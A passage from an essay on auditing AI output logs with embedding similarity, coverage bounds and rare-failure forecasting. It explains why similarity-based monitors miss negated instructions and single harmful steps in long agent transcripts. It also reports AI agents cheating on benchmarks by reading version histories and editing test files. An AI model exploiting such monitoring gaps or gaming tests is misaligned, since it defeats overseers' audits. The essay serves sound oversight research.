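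The study is small. Each combination has ten pairs, one annotator labelled them, and a single AI model wrote the corpora of short software and clinical instructions. The best AUROC is 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.00, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The deployed check is only one system, but its failure is clear because no broken instruction came near the threshold.

### Which changes an embedding registers

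Larger tests confirm the weakness and show that it depends on the kind of change. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) used sentence pairs that contain nearly the same words in a different order, such as "the nurse warned the doctor" and "the doctor warned the nurse". Word overlap was the same for paraphrases and non-paraphrases. On 900 English pairs, typical embedding models separated the two with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65, and the best reached 0.70.

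This is well below Frias's best results, although both studies tested models from the same BGE family. The gap is probably because Frias's reversals add a new word, while Deng's pairs mostly rearrange the same words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a similar divide in two recent embedding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Both were nearly perfect when the altered sentence named a different person or place, but struggled when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or who did what to whom.

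Deng also gave language models both sentences together, and a simple classifier on their internal states reached 0.90 to 0.96. When the same models processed each sentence separately, a simple classifier given both results did little better than guessing. An embedding model also has to compress each text separately, before anyone knows which difference will matter.

Semantic caches are the closest thing to premise 3 in everyday use. They save money by reusing a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, note that "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" are highly similar but need different answers. On two public collections totaling about 210,000 requests, a loose similarity threshold gave wrong answers to between 11% and 34% of requests. The true rates are lower, because a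 human check found that some highly similar pairs were mislabeled.

Similarity seems to be a weak guide in conversations too. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74 for using embedding distance to identify acceptable reuse of cached responses.

An audit requires coarser distinctions than a cache does. Returning an explanation of how to pause a subscription to a user who asked how to cancel it is a cache error, but an auditor would judge both explanations safe. Most cache errors would therefore do no harm in an audit, which fails only when a small difference between two outputs makes one of them dangerous.

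### Harmful and harmless text

Few researchers have measured distances between dangerous and safe outputs on the same subject. *HarmProfile* (2026) plots the embeddings of harmful material from several models and finds that they group by subject. Hate speech, privacy violations and sexual content form tight clusters, while fraud and illicit activity spread out and partly overlap. The plot compares kinds of harm with each other, so it can't show whether a guide to committing fraud lies near a guide to recognising it. The two guides are probably close together if the embedding groups texts by subject.

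Most other evidence concerns prompts. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trains a classifier on prompt embeddings, and ordinary harmful prompts are easy to tell from benign ones. But DrAttack, an attack that gives a harmful request a benign framing, moves the embedding into the region between the two groups. On average, the classifier gave these prompts a 0.05 probability of being harmful.

A harder test uses harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a classifier that used only the text of such prompts had an AUROC of 0.73. Classifiers trained on the internal states of four language models reached 0.88 to 0.93, but their scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 on a second set of prompts by other writers. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first set caught only 19% to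 34% of the toxic ones in the second.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not establish premise 3. The classifier learns from labelled examples which combination of numbers indicates harm, and can ignore the rest. A distance adds up differences in all the numbers, most of which reflect subject and wording. So two outputs can be very close together even when the classifier labels one harmful and the other harmless.

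### One harmful step in a long transcript

A further problem with transcripts of an agent's work is that changing one step can barely change the embedding of a long transcript. A simple way to embed a transcript is to embed each step and average the results. Suppose the transcript has k steps, each step's embedding has length 1, and no two steps have a negative cosine similarity. If we replace one step with any other that meets these conditions, the old and new averages have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 1/k.

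To prove this, let C be the sum of the k − 1 embeddings that stay the same, v the embedding of the old step and w the embedding of the new one, and let X = |C|² + C·v + C·w. The similarity of the two averages is the cosine between C + v and C + w. Its numerator is X + v·w, which is at least X because v·w is not negative. Its denominator is the product of the two lengths, which is at most the average of their squares, X + 1. The cosine is therefore at least X/(X + 1), and since X is at least k − 1, it is at least (k − 1)/k.

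When one step is replaced, the lowest possible similarity is 0.95 with 20 steps and 0.99 with 100, however harmful the new step is. If 20 steps are all alike and an unrelated one replaces the last, the similarity is 0.9986.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested methods for detecting agent transcripts into which an AI model had inserted one to three steps that didn't belong. The best of three standard detectors working on averaged embeddings found 57% of the altered transcripts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.69. A model that read the steps in order scored 0.88 to 0.94, though it did worse on longer transcripts. Many of the inserted steps were merely out of place, such as closing a music app, so the test measures how well a method finds oddities rather than harm.

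Many embedding models process a whole text at once, which isn't the same as averaging its sentences, but the effect is similar. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove that the mean distance between k sentences and their average is

1 − √(1 − D × (k − 1)/k),

where D is the mean distance between the sentences themselves. For 20 sentences, this is 0.05 when D is 0.1 and 0.28 when D is 0.5, so the average of a varied text is a poor likeness of most of its sentences. When they gave a real model ten sentences as one text, the two quantities still rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

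In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to reverse one claim in a document, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and altered documents. They then scored both whole documents in each pair against search queries on the topic. With two recent embedding models, the scores typically differed by about 0.01. The queries didn't ask for either version of the claim, so a small difference isn't necessarily a fault in a search engine, but it does suggest that reversing one claim barely changes a document's embedding.

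Better ways of averaging may reduce the dilution. *LMK > CLS* (2026) averages only the embeddings of special marker tokens, which preserves more local detail and improves search in long texts. But the result is still an average, and search requires embeddings to preserve a document's topic, which one harmful step may hardly change.

### A cover with a threshold of 0.9

Suppose an auditor treats two outputs as alike when their cosine similarity is at least 0.9, a radius of 0.1 in cosine distance. With the model that Frias audited, the instructions to withhold the study drug and to administer it are 0.04 apart, so each would represent the other. If the log contains both and greedy selection picks the safe one, the auditor reads it and applies the same verdict to the unsafe one. With averaged embeddings, under the conditions of the proof, any transcript of ten or more steps would also represent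 every copy of itself with one step replaced.

A smaller radius doesn't solve this. Some of the meaning-breaking changes were only 0.0003 from the original, while the faithful versions were between 0.007 and 0.13 away. A radius small enough to separate every change in meaning, as the condition on the separation Δ requires, would also give each faithful version its own representative. The extra representatives only add reading time, but an auditor who doesn't have that time must enlarge the radius again, which puts the reversals back in the safe neighbourhoods.

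The same threshold also means different things with different embedding models. Gao and colleagues embedded the same sentences with three widely used models and found mean distances of about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.1 is half the mean distance in the first model and an eighth of it in the third, so an auditor can't copy a threshold from someone who used another model.

These experiments show how close a dangerous output would be to a safe version of itself, but not how often a log contains both. Safe versions are most likely to exist when a model answers the same request many times or an evaluator repeats a task. The group of 400 in the log of 10,000, with its twelve dangerous members, is an example.

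### Choosing or training another embedding

Models differ widely, but switching to a better one did not fix the deployed check. When Frias used the model that had done best in the balanced test, it scored 0.485 on one set of changes and 0.433 on another, where guessing gives 0.5. The model could distinguish meanings when word overlap was equal, but in these sets the reversals mostly shared more words with the original than the faithful versions did. Correcting for word overlap raised the score to 0.750 on the first set but only to 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session, so a team that tested only on its own examples would have wrongly thought the problem largely solved.

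Changing the distance formula can do even less. Frias found a program that converted cosine similarities into distances in a curved space, and proved that the conversion left the ranking of neighbours unchanged.

Training can greatly improve how a model handles the changes it targets. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trained a model on 248,000 examples containing negated and hedged sentences. One test, NevIR, uses two documents that differ in a negation and two questions, one for each document. The model must rank the right document first for both questions, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. Training raised the score from 8% to 41%, but it lowered the model's average score on search tasks from 43 to 36 and on clustering from 44 to 37. The drop in clustering matters for a cover, which depends on similar outputs being close together.

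The training pushed "I will not go to school" away from "I will go to school", but it pulled "I will probably go to school" closer. That is reasonable for most purposes, since a hedged statement is closer in meaning to the original than its negation is. But weakened obligations were among the worst failures in Frias's audit, and this training might well make them harder to detect.

Training on one kind of change doesn't reliably help with others. In Deng's study, training on reordered sentences raised the AUROC of three embedding models to between 0.87 and 0.93, but lowered their AUROC at recognising duplicate questions, in one case from 0.83 to 0.69. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that training on one negation test did not reliably improve results on another.

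The information may already be in the embedding, but with too little weight to affect the distance. Cao gives more weight to the numbers that best distinguish negations from paraphrases, and recommends the new weights only for tasks where negation matters. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that match images to text, and found that a search for pictures with no umbrella ranked pictures in almost the same order as a search for umbrellas. Estimating whether the object was present and then reversing the score outside the model gave the right order 89% of the time. Both repairs require someone to name the important difference in advance, and an auditor can do that only for dangers someone has already thought of.

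A model that reads two texts together can correct some of these errors. Deng built a question-answering system whose database contained near-copies with different meanings. When the right entry had such a near-copy, embeddings alone chose correctly 47% of the time. Having a language model compare the ten best candidates with the question raised this to 83%. In an audit, such a model could compare each unread output with its representative, but it would also reject many harmless pairs, since two outputs can differ in meaning and both be safe. Some of the ready-made models that Deng tested for reading both texts together did no better than embeddings.

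### Embedding a summary

An auditor can also have an AI model summarise each output and embed the summary, as Zhong and colleagues do with agent actions in *Hodoscope*. Writing the summaries in a uniform style should reduce differences in wording and so move faithful rewordings closer together. Because summaries are shorter, a single change should also affect similarity more. If three sentences replace a hundred steps, changing one sentence can lower the similarity of the averaged embeddings to 0.67, whereas changing one step could lower it only to 0.99.

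This works only if the summary mentions the harmful step, and a summariser will leave out a step it classifies as routine. Even if the summary mentions the step, the original problem can return. "The agent deleted the backups after asking for permission" and "The agent deleted the backups without asking for permission" differ by one word. A summariser could be told to record whether the agent had permission as a separate label, and the auditor could then select outputs by that label instead of relying on the distance between the two sentences.

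## From the recorded outputs to those still to come

We can select only outputs that are already in the log, but a model in use keeps producing new ones. Premise 4 of the audit argument is that the log contains the kinds of output the model will produce. To test this premise, we can treat every output as an independent draw from a fixed distribution, which depends on the model, its settings and the prompts people send. So far, coverage has meant coverage of the log, but we can also define coverage of the distribution as the chance that the next output will lie within the radius of a representative.

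Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 20,000 outputs. The chance that a log of 10,000 outputs contains no such answer is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 61%. In that case, an auditor would not find one in any selection from the log, or even by reading all of it. The model would still give about 50 dangerous answers over its next million outputs.

### Why coverage of the log is optimistic

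ProbCover's stated aim is to cover the distribution, which is unknown, so Yehuda and colleagues use the log instead. The same log then supplies both the representatives and the estimate of their coverage. This estimate is too high, because every representative covers itself and greedy selection prefers outputs that happen to have many neighbours in this particular log.

Coverage of the log can be much higher than coverage of the model's output distribution. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 logged outputs belong to common groups and the other 1,000 are one-offs that resemble nothing else in the log. A full cover includes all 1,000 one-offs and covers 100% of the log. But the model evidently produces a one-off about a tenth of the time, and a new one-off will probably resemble none of the earlier ones, so the same cover covers only about 90% of the distribution.

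### Testing a cover on fresh outputs

An auditor can avoid this error by measuring coverage on fresh outputs that were not used to choose the representatives or the radius. Nobody has to read these outputs, because a computer can embed each one and find the distance to its nearest representative.

Let u be the uncovered share of the distribution. The chance that n fresh outputs all lie within the radius of a representative is (1 − u)^n. If u were 0.3%, this would happen to 1,000 fresh outputs only about 5% of the time, and if u were larger, it would happen even less often. So if all 1,000 are within the radius, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that u is below about 0.3%. In general, the limit is the value of u that solves

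(1 − u)^n = 0.05.

For small u, the natural logarithm of 1 − u is close to −u, so u is about ln(20)/n, or 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and often use it for side effects that have not yet appeared in a medical trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stressing in 1983 that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

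| Fresh outputs, all within the radius | Uncovered share is below | Uncovered outputs in the next million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | up to 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

If one of 1,000 fresh outputs is uncovered, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.47%. The auditor should probably read that output, since it resembles nothing they have read. But if they add it to the representatives, they need another fresh sample to measure the new cover.

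The rule also requires independent draws. Outputs within a conversation tend to resemble each other, so a thousand outputs from ten long conversations may carry little more information than ten independent outputs.

### Bounds that hold for every selection

The auditor can use a fresh sample to test a single cover chosen beforehand. A uniform bound holds for every possible choice of representatives at once, so with one the auditor could use the same log to choose the representatives and to measure their coverage.

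The size of a uniform bound depends on how flexible the neighbourhoods are. A family of sets shatters a group of points if, for every subset of the group, some set in the family contains that subset and no other point of the group. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest group that the family can shatter. Intervals on a line can shatter two points, because an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. They cannot shatter three, because any interval that contains the two outer points also contains the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. A family with a high VC dimension can fit accidental patterns in a log, which makes coverage of the log a less reliable guide to coverage of the distribution.

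Do, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning*, worked out the VC dimension of neighbourhoods measured by angle. If each embedding is a list of 768 numbers, neighbourhoods of a fixed radius have a VC dimension of 768. The combined neighbourhoods of k representatives have a VC dimension at most 2k × log(3k) times as large, so the bound for 50 representatives is several hundred thousand.

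Let D be the VC dimension of single neighbourhoods. The chance that coverage of the log and coverage of the distribution differ by t or more, for any choice of k representatives, is at most

(C/t) × √(2 × D × k × log(3k) / n),

where C is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. Even if C were only 1, the formula would give more than 6 for a log of 10,000 outputs and 50 representatives, whatever the value of t. A chance can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Under the same assumption about C, guaranteeing an error below one percentage point with 95% confidence would take more than a trillion outputs.

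Real embeddings may vary in far fewer than 768 independent directions, but this doesn't automatically improve the bound. Do and colleagues prove that neighbourhoods can shatter large groups of points that lie almost exactly on a flat, low-dimensional surface. They obtain bounds that depend on the smaller number of directions, but only by assuming that the data are spread smoothly enough. Changing to a distance that depends on how crowded the data are, like those in *Fermat ProbCover*, can even make the VC dimension arbitrarily large.

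Since the representatives come from the log, a simple counting argument gives a better bound. Fix any 90 positions in a log of 10,000. The other 9,910 outputs are fresh as far as those 90 are concerned, so if the 90 leave a share u of the distribution uncovered, they cover all the others with a chance of (1 − u)^9,910. There are about 10^222 ways to choose 90 positions. The chance that any of them gives a full cover of the log while leaving more than u of the distribution uncovered is therefore at most

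10^222 × (1 − u)^9,910.

This falls to 5% when u is about 5%. So an auditor with a full cover of 90 representatives can say with 95% confidence that they cover at least 95% of the distribution, with no assumption about dimensions. The result barely changes if we account for the auditor not having fixed the number 90 in advance. If 1,000 fresh outputs all lie within the radius, the upper limit on the uncovered share drops from 5% to 0.3%, so there is little reason to use a uniform bound when fresh outputs are available.

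### Estimating how much is still unseen

An auditor may also want to know how often the model will produce a kind of output that is missing from the log altogether. The probability that the next output will be of an unseen kind is called the missing mass. Good–Turing estimation, which dates from 1953, estimates it as

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of outputs).

In the shop assistant's log of six replies, only the one about the broken zip has no other reply of its kind, so the estimate is 1/6, or about 17%.

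We can see why this works by removing each reply in turn and checking whether the remaining five contain another of its kind. Only the broken zip reply has no match. So one reply in six was new compared with the others, and we can expect the next reply to have about the same chance of being new. The same reasoning gives an estimate of 10% for the log with 1,000 one-offs.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the estimate to study facts that appear only once in a model's training data. It quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by at most

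1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 10,000 outputs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 5 percentage points. The 10,000 outputs in the log fall into 90 groups, none with a single member, so the estimated missing mass is zero, but the guarantee still allows up to 5%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 26 million outputs.

The result also depends on how finely the auditor divides outputs into kinds. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to kinds seen fewer than a chosen number of times and test it on recordings from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds, and adding sensor tilt and movement intensity gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability was in kinds with fewer than five recordings.

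Pal and colleagues calculated that 95% by taking each kind's share of the sample as its probability, which gives unseen kinds a probability of zero, so it isn't a Good–Turing estimate. But the effect of a finer division is real, and an auditor who reduces the radius will see it too. More outputs will have no neighbours, and the estimated missing mass will rise, though the model has not changed.

A new output within one radius of a recorded output may still be outside every representative's radius. With a full cover and distances measured as angles, it is at most two radii from a representative, because the recorded output is itself within one radius of a representative.

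### Why rare and dangerous are different questions

These bounds concern how much probability lies outside the cover or in unseen kinds, and they don't depend on what the outputs contain. If up to 3,000 of the next million outputs may fall outside the cover, anywhere from none to all of them could be dangerous.

Covered outputs can also be dangerous. Suppose the model behind the log of 10,000 keeps producing the same 90 groups in the same proportions. A full cover of 90 representatives then has a true missing mass of zero, because every fresh output will lie within the radius of a representative. Yet the next million outputs will include about 1,700 dangerous ones, of which 1,200 belong to the mixed group of 400, and there is a 97% chance that the representative the auditor read for that group was safe. An auditor could find this danger in fresh outputs only by reading them, and reading a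 random sample bounds the rate of danger without any cover.

Pal and colleagues also propose a version of their measure that multiplies the probability of each rarely seen kind by a weight for how serious a failure in that kind would be. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but someone has to supply a weight for every kind, including those nobody has seen.

### When users, prompts or the model change

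A sample of last month's outputs, however large, supports conclusions about next month only if the distribution stays the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore treats the number of test inputs and their representativeness as separate conditions. If the shop starts selling medicines, three million fresh replies about clothes can't show how its assistant will answer questions about doses. If the shop installs a new model, the replies may change even when customers ask the same questions.

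When a model is about to change, an auditor can build a new log before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent conversations between ChatGPT users and an existing OpenAI model, removed the last reply from each, and had the next model write a new one. They used the new replies to predict how common 20 kinds of misbehaviour would be after release, and later compared the predictions with real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

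When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from old prompts. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for an auditor who has to use last month's prompts, but the test covered one release and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The researchers also expected to detect a new kind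 of misbehaviour only if it appeared in at least about 0.003% of replies, or one in 33,000.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside auditors generally can't access private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute and found that the predictions were weaker but still informative.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the chance of a rare harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the worst rewording of that request, the estimate was 19%. If users began to favour that wording, the rate of harmful answers could rise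 sharply while the prompts' embeddings barely changed.

### Forecasting failures that the log does not contain

A log usually contains one answer to each prompt, which shows whether the model failed that time but not how likely it was to fail. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

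An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even rare mistakes could matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests at least once. But the same judge flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows a specified behaviour, and then look at how p grows among the worst prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

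For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁸ and the worst 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives exponents of 4.5 for the worst 0.01% and about 3.4 for the worst 0.001%. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is a p of about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, although no prompt in the test had a p close to that. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

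They tested forecasts for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating thousands of answers.

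These forecasts don't need a harmful output in the log, so they can go beyond what any selection from it could show. But someone has to name the behaviour in advance and have a way to measure its probability. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt.

Estimating p by repetition is expensive when p is small. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal states to make an unsafe version of it, generate answers from that version, and weight each answer by

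(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1/10 under the unsafe version and 1/10,000 under the original. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version will produce it about 50 times, and each occurrence has a weight of 1/1,000, the ratio of the two probabilities. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1/10,000, although the original model would probably have produced no such answer in 500 attempts. In the reported experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from plain repetition. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack.

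Researchers have had less success with even rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only the probability that a very small model produces a particular next token. Some methods often found no example and returned an estimate of zero, which an auditor could easily mistake for safety. Another tended to overestimate the probability.

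### Drawing out rare outputs

An auditor with access to the model can also try to make it produce rare outputs and add them to the log. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a method that seeks varied answers to a single harmful request. The method starts many short partial answers, keeps those that are promising and different from each other, extends them, and repeats. It drew out harmful answers about as often as large-scale random sampling, using 8% to 29% as much computation. When the number of answers was limited, it succeeded 26% to 40% more often than random sampling and an older method for producing varied text.

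Here, choosing for variety does find harmful outputs. Hajra and colleagues attribute this to the distance between harmful answers and refusals. "I can't help with that" is very different from a list of instructions, and when they plotted 1,024 answers to each of three requests, most of the harmful ones formed their own clusters. But each of the twelve dangerous outputs in the group of 400 closely resembles hundreds of safe ones, so a method that discards near-copies to increase variety could discard those twelve.

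Finding an output this way shows that the model can produce it, but not how often it will in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare ever to occur, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

A failed search can still be good evidence of safety if the search succeeds much more often on dangerous models than on acceptable ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a search gets harmful outputs from 90% of models with an elevated risk and from 10% of acceptable ones. One failed search is then as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers in an ordinary test of whether the rate of harm is 0.1% or 0.05%. But if the search succeeds on 90% of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of safety. An auditor therefore has to try the search on models already known to be safe or dangerous before interpreting its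 failure on a new one.

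## How similarity-based selection has fared in tests

Only tests on real outputs can show whether choosing by similarity beats random reading, because the answer depends on where the harmful outputs lie. The test closest to an audit is in *Hodoscope*, where Zhong and colleagues ranked AI agents' actions for human review.

### Ranking agents' actions for review

Each transcript was split into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarised every action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out project details such as file names. An embedding model turned each summary into 3,072 numbers, and a program then placed the summaries on a flat map that keeps similar ones close together. The selection rules used distances on this map.

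There were three test sets. In Commit0, agents had to rewrite code that had been removed from a software project, but the project's version history still contained the original. In ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass only by cheating. The third set came from a coding model called iQuest working on SWE-bench, a test of fixing known software faults, where the version history also contained the answers. A strict pattern-matching rule counted only two things as misbehaviour: looking up the history and, in ImpossibleBench, editing the test files. A human reader might have noticed some other form of cheating sooner.

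The full method compares groups of agents. On Commit0 and SWE-bench the other groups were other models, and on ImpossibleBench the other group was the same model working on the ordinary versions of the tasks. At each step, the method picks the action with the highest value of

(weight for how much more common such actions are in this group than in the others) × (distance to the nearest action already picked).

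Zhong and colleagues also tried two reduced versions. One weights actions by how crowded their region is within the group, without any comparison. The other drops the weight, which leaves farthest-first selection. The table gives the average position of the first confirmed misbehaviour and its standard deviation over ten runs, each on a random half of the actions.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
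|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour as a share of actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Full method | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Density and distance, no group comparison | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Distance alone (farthest-first) | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Uniform random reading | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

Random reading performed as expected. If a share p of the actions is misbehaviour, someone reading actions at random needs about 1/p reads to reach the first case, which gives 6, 89 and 30 reads here.

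Farthest-first selection had worse averages than random reading on all three sets in Zhong and colleagues' table, although they write that it did worse on two. With ten runs and such a wide spread, the gap on any single set could be chance. But farthest-first selection also put fewer cases of misbehaviour among the first 20 actions on each list, with averages of 1.2, 0.1 and 0.3, compared with 3.3, 0.2 and 0.7 for random reading. The spread for random reading looks small only because each run averages 100 random orders. An auditor who draws one random order should expect a spread about as large as the average.

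### Why density and comparison helped

The agents repeated the same tricks many times, so their misbehaviour formed compact clusters on the map. Farthest-first selection spreads its picks across the map regardless of how many actions lie in each part. Once it has picked one action in or near a compact cluster, the rest of the cluster ranks lower, though weighting by density counteracts this.

The group comparison mattered most on ImpossibleBench, where the misbehaviour was rarest. Most crowded regions there probably contain routine work, such as reading files and running tests. The same model also does this work on ordinary tasks, so the comparison gives such work little weight.

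Looking only for actions that other groups don't perform was less effective. Zhong and colleagues tested this with HDBSCAN, a standard clustering program, ranking actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters. Even after they tuned its main setting using the correct answers, the first misbehaviour on SWE-bench came at position 87, three times as late as with random reading. This ranking cannot separate one-off oddities from habits that only one group has.

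Greedy set cover starts in the most crowded regions, while farthest-first selection starts among the outliers, so the poor result for farthest-first doesn't transfer directly. The version that uses density and distance but no comparison is more similar to greedy set cover, because it also starts in crowded regions and then moves away from what it has picked. It clearly beat random reading on Commit0 and SWE-bench, but on ImpossibleBench the spread is too wide to tell whether it did. This is encouraging for greedy selection, but only for misbehaviour that agents repeat often enough to make a region crowded.

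Zhong and colleagues similarly warn that their own method may miss misbehaviour that occurs in very few transcripts, perhaps only one, because it may not form a visible cluster. They expect that finding it would take further assumptions or targeted supervision. The comparison also loses much of its advantage when all groups misbehave equally often.

Their measure stops at the first case found, so it can make a cover look better than it is. In the log of 10,000, someone reading at random would reach the first of the 17 dangerous outputs after about 556 reads on average. Greedy selection would reach one after about 69, because it always selects a member of the isolated group between its 51st and 90th picks. It would therefore score eight times better on this measure, although it would usually miss all twelve dangerous outputs in the group of 400.

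The results also depended on embedding summaries of the actions. When Zhong and colleagues embedded the raw text, the first misbehaviour on SWE-bench moved from position 3 to position 31, about the same as random reading. On the other two sets it moved from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 8. They suggest that raw text groups actions by the project's vocabulary rather than by what the agent was trying to do. Replacing the summariser and the embedding model with weaker ones from 2024 made little difference, so the instruction to leave out project details seems to have mattered more than the models' capability. Processing about 12,000 actions cost roughly $35.

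The researchers also used the method to find a previously unreported flaw in the Commit0 benchmark. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the version history, the score of the model MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50% to 19%. In each of the three case studies, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and looked at no more than twelve actions on the map.

### Finding a classifier's confident errors

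Between 2016 and 2020, several researchers studied the similar problem of finding cases where an image or text classifier is confident but wrong, using a limited number of human verdicts. Their classifiers were far simpler than today's language models, but the researchers tested set cover and coverage more directly than most recent work does.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats, which learns to go by colour and confidently labels a white dog as a cat. To find such errors, they first sort the items into groups with greedy weighted set cover. Each candidate group contains every item that fits a short description, and its weight is lower if its members have similar features and the classifier is similarly confident about them. The greedy algorithm repeatedly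 adds the group that covers the most new items per unit of weight, which keeps the total weight within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

They warn that items with similar features and similar confidence can still differ in whether the classifier is wrong, so they don't read one item per group and extend the verdict to the rest. Instead, they use a bandit algorithm to estimate each group's unknown error rate as more items are read. The algorithm first reads one random item from each group. After that, it keeps choosing the group with the highest score, which is the average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for groups it has sampled less. In the log of 10,000 outputs, its first 90 reads would amount to a full cover with ties broken at random. The dangerous output it found in the isolated group would raise that group's score, making the algorithm more likely to return there.

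On a collection of cat and dog photographs, this method did better than random selection, selecting the least confident predictions, and two rules that picked the images least similar to the training data. But the budget was a fifth of the items. The same fraction of the log of 10,000 would be 2,000 reads, enough to give uniform random reading a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 17 dangerous outputs.

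Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, argued that simply counting the errors found is a poor way to score a search. It gives full credit for finding the same kind of error again and again. Their score adds up, over all items,

(the classifier's confidence about the item) × (the item's similarity to the nearest error found).

Only errors count towards this coverage, whereas in an audit every output the auditor reads covers its neighbourhood. The errors' locations aren't known in advance, so the search estimates the chance of an error from the error rate seen so far in each cluster. It then selects the item with the largest expected gain. On four data sets, this search beat bandit-based methods.

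Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, tested a much simpler rule on the same four data sets. The rule selects the predictions about which the classifier is least confident. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each data set and allowed 100 reads per sample. On all four data sets, the rule achieved a higher coverage score than the search that Bansal and Weld had designed to maximise that score.

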